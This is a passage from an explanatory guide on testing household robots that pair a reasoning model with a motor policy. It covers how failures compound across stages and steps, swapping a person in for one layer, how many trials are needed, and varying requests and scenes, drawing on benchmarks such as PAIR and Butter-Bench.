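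Each rate has to come from trials in which the earlier stages succeeded. Otherwise the figures can be misleading, as *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows. It tested robots on 40 tasks in simulated homes with smart appliances. The VLAs completed at most 1.2% of the steps that involved placing an object, mostly because they had already failed to pick it up or open a door. In full tasks, π0.5 with a planner above it succeeded at operating an appliance only 0.4% of the time. When each attempt started with the earlier steps already done, π0.5 succeeded 11.5% of the time. Those attempts used scenes from training, which may explain part of the difference.

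The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the job, the robot finishes

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

of its jobs. Ten steps isn't unusual, since the human demonstrations in *PAIR* averaged 9.9. To finish 95% of ten-step jobs, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

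The ten-step calculation assumes that steps fail independently. If they don't, a robot whose steps each succeed 95% of the time could finish anywhere from 50% to 95% of its jobs. Suppose one kitchen in twenty is so dark that every step fails there, while every step works in the others. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole job. If instead no two steps fail on the same job, the ten 5% failure rates add up and the robot finishes only half its jobs.

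The four-stage formula is exact when all its rates come from the same set of trials. It can be inaccurate if the tester measures interpretation on one set of tables and movement on another, because clutter may make both harder.

Robots can also recover from mistakes. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026), a layered policy succeeded 83.3% of the time without replanning and 89.8% with it. If the kitchen robot detects half of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same 95% chance of success, its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 60% to about 77%.

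Two errors can cancel out. The reasoning layer may wrongly select the blue mug, while the arm picks up the white one, as it usually does. The formula counts this as a failure even though the robot picked up the right mug. A tester should therefore measure the final outcome directly and use the rates for each stage to decide what to fix.

### Swapping in a person

To find the faulty layer, the tester can replace one layer with a person and run the same requests again. A person replacing the reasoning layer should receive only the images and messages that layer receives, and send only the commands it can send. A person replacing the motor layer should operate the robot by remote control without hearing the request, because someone who heard it might pick up the right mug even when the command names the wrong one.

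*PAIR* has the clearest published version of this test, although it used correct plans and scripted movements instead of people. "Progress" in the table is the average share of a plan that the robot completed before the first step it never finished. Where two figures appear, the first is for π0.5 and the second for GR00T N1.7.

| Source of the plan | Source of the movement | Progress |
|---|---|---|
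| Qwen3-VL-8B | VLA | 6.6% and 7.0% |
| Correct plan | VLA | 6.3% and 9.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Scripted, always succeeds | 34.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, the best planner tested | Scripted, always succeeds | 57.3% |
| Correct plan | Scripted, always succeeds | 100% |

The tests with scripted movements showed that the planner was failing too. A tester who replaced only the planner might have missed this, because that change hardly helped. Correct plans helped more when the robot could also operate appliances through software, raising progress to 24.2% and 17.2%, but the VLAs still got stuck on walking, grasping and doors.

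Neither VLA completed any of 120 full trials in any setup. A person operating the robot had completed every task in the training scenes, so the robot's body was capable of the work. Pyo and colleagues had only 340 demonstrations for training and didn't test the strongest planners, so the low scores don't represent the best current robots.

*Butter-Bench* replaced the reasoning layer with people. Three operators used the same tools as the models, through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. They averaged 95%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. The tools and the robot were good enough, so most of the gap came from the models. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, people with hand controllers likewise got the robot to do what Claude's program couldn't.

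Substituting a person for one part of the system can lead evaluators to blame the wrong part if the person gets better information. In *RoboMME* (2026), the benchmark that Jedlicki and colleagues used, 18 people watched video clips and chose actions, which a planner with perfect knowledge of the scene carried out. They succeeded in 90.5% of 800 trials. Astra scored 77.8% with the same kind of planner, which looks like weaker reasoning, but it had received only one camera frame for every 1.5 seconds. When Jedlicki and colleagues supplied more frames and corrected a prompt, changing six of the 16 tasks, Astra reached 92.3%, so the interface had been limiting its score. The older GPT-4o improved only from 30.8% to 31.9%, so its low score was mostly due to the model itself.

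A robot does not always perform best when a person chooses its subtasks. In the *π0.5* (2025) tests, the model did slightly better with its own choices than with a human expert's. Its subtasks may have suited the movement part better because the same network produced both the subtasks and the movements. In the Hi Robot tests, by contrast, human commands led to almost flawless execution.

Builders can also swap one model for another while keeping everything else fixed, as Hu and colleagues did. Of the three VLAs they tried, a small one they had tuned on the same simulator they tested in performed worst. They suspect the tuning made it less responsive to differently worded commands. A test of the VLA alone on familiar phrases could easily have missed this problem.

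Fixing one fault may reveal another. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, one system wrongly marked 16.2% of its subgoals as complete. Adding verification cut this to 3.4%. The main limit was then the low-level policy's ability to handle objects.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot leaves the coffee alone in all 100 trials. If it disturbs the coffee with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.03. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, a robot that clears one table a day would disturb the coffee about once a month.

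As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, which few buyers will run. For rare but serious harm, a limit in the motor layer is more practical than proving safety through repeated trials.

Ordinary success rates are also less precise than they look. If the robot succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 53% to 89%. With 75 successes in 100 trials, it runs from about 66% to 82%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found that the most common number of real trials per condition was ten. It also notes that 20 trials per method aren't enough to reliably distinguish two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

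A tester comparing two robots can save effort by giving both the same starting scenes. The survey estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference. Graded scores can also reduce the number of trials. The survey cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with graded scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that uses graded scores and lets the tester stop once there is enough evidence. The condition about the coffee should still be pass or fail, because clearing the table while spilling the coffee isn't a partial success.

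A hundred trials at one table test fewer than a hundred different situations. If the robot does several jobs in a row without anyone resetting the room, each job also depends on how the previous one left it. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, therefore recommends treating a whole run as one observation or adjusting for the dependence between jobs.

The tester should use the actual robot that will go into the kitchen. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a policy that inserted a pipe 93.3% of the time succeeded in only one of ten trials on a second Franka FR3 arm. Simulation can't replace this test either. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 on the real arm. If the reasoning layer runs in the cloud, an update can change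 the robot's behaviour after the robot has passed, so the buyer should repeat part of the test after each update.

### Asking for the same thing again

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time on one request has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The tester should repeat some requests in the same scene and compare the plans as well as the outcomes.

In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) used such repeats to find two problems that a completion score would have hidden. They connected OpenAI's o3 model to the existing skills of two robots, an indoor robot with an arm and a farm robot that they tested in simulation. When they asked the indoor robot to put a multimeter in a box and take the box to another table, it usually succeeded with a similar plan. But sometimes it found the multimeter, left to look for the box, and then had to come back for the multimeter.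 It also occasionally put the box down without checking that the table had free space.

The farm robot had to interrupt its rounds when its battery ran low. Nobody had specified how far to recharge, and across runs it chose 80%, 90% or 100%. Any of these might be acceptable, but an owner who expects the robot back at a certain time would notice the difference. A tester who sees such variation should find out whether the person has a preference and add any such preference to the written outcome.

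Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably control the model. When someone asked for any tool to "screw with", it chose a screwdriver over a power drill, even though the prompt warned that the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The planned movement would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The model also checked for new events irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession, and repeated changes to the prompt didn't fix this.

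Lima and colleagues intended their seven experiments as proofs of concept. The experiments show kinds of inconsistency that a tester should look for, but they didn't measure how often these occur. The model is also old by now.

### Changing the words, the scene and the right answer

Repeating a trial shows whether the robot is consistent, but a robot that has memorised one table setup can be consistent too. The other trials should therefore vary what the person says and what is on the table.

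| Change | Example | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Could you take the dishes? I'm still drinking that." | The outcome is the same as for the original request |
| New scene | The coffee is now in the white mug | It leaves the white mug and takes the blue one |
| A remark | "That blue mug was a present." | It doesn't move anything |
| An impossible request | "Put the plates in the dishwasher", in a kitchen without one | It explains the problem and leaves the plates alone |
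| A reason to wait | The person is still holding the glass | It waits or asks before reaching for the glass |

The wording of a person's request and the wording of the builder's system prompt need separate tests. Cardenas and colleagues reworded ROSClaw's system prompt twice, and completion rates on eight simple tasks differed by less than three percentage points. This suggests that the prompt's exact wording matters little for these tasks, but it doesn't show how the robot handles different ways of asking for the same thing.

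In one of the hardest tasks in *Butter-Bench*, the robot had to wait until the person confirmed they had taken the butter. The models managed this in 10% of runs and the human operators in 67%. In one run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and went back to its charger six seconds later. In another task, the person had moved away from their marked place, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. Every model failed this in every run, while the human operators always succeeded.

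A robot that correctly refuses an impossible request may then offer to do something else it can't do. Lima and colleagues' farm robot declined to "Fly to Paris" and to do a somersault, but after refusing the somersault, it offered to drive in patterns that it couldn't drive either. The tester should therefore accept the robot's offer and see what it does.

Sharrock and colleagues also point out a problem with scoring caution as failure. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, tried to get a closer look, got lost and gave no answer. The benchmark counted this as a failure, although an owner would often want the robot to look again. A tester can record "wrong action" and "no action" separately, since a plate left on the table is much easier to fix than coffee poured down the sink. The test still needs enough ordinary requests that a robot can't pass by never moving.
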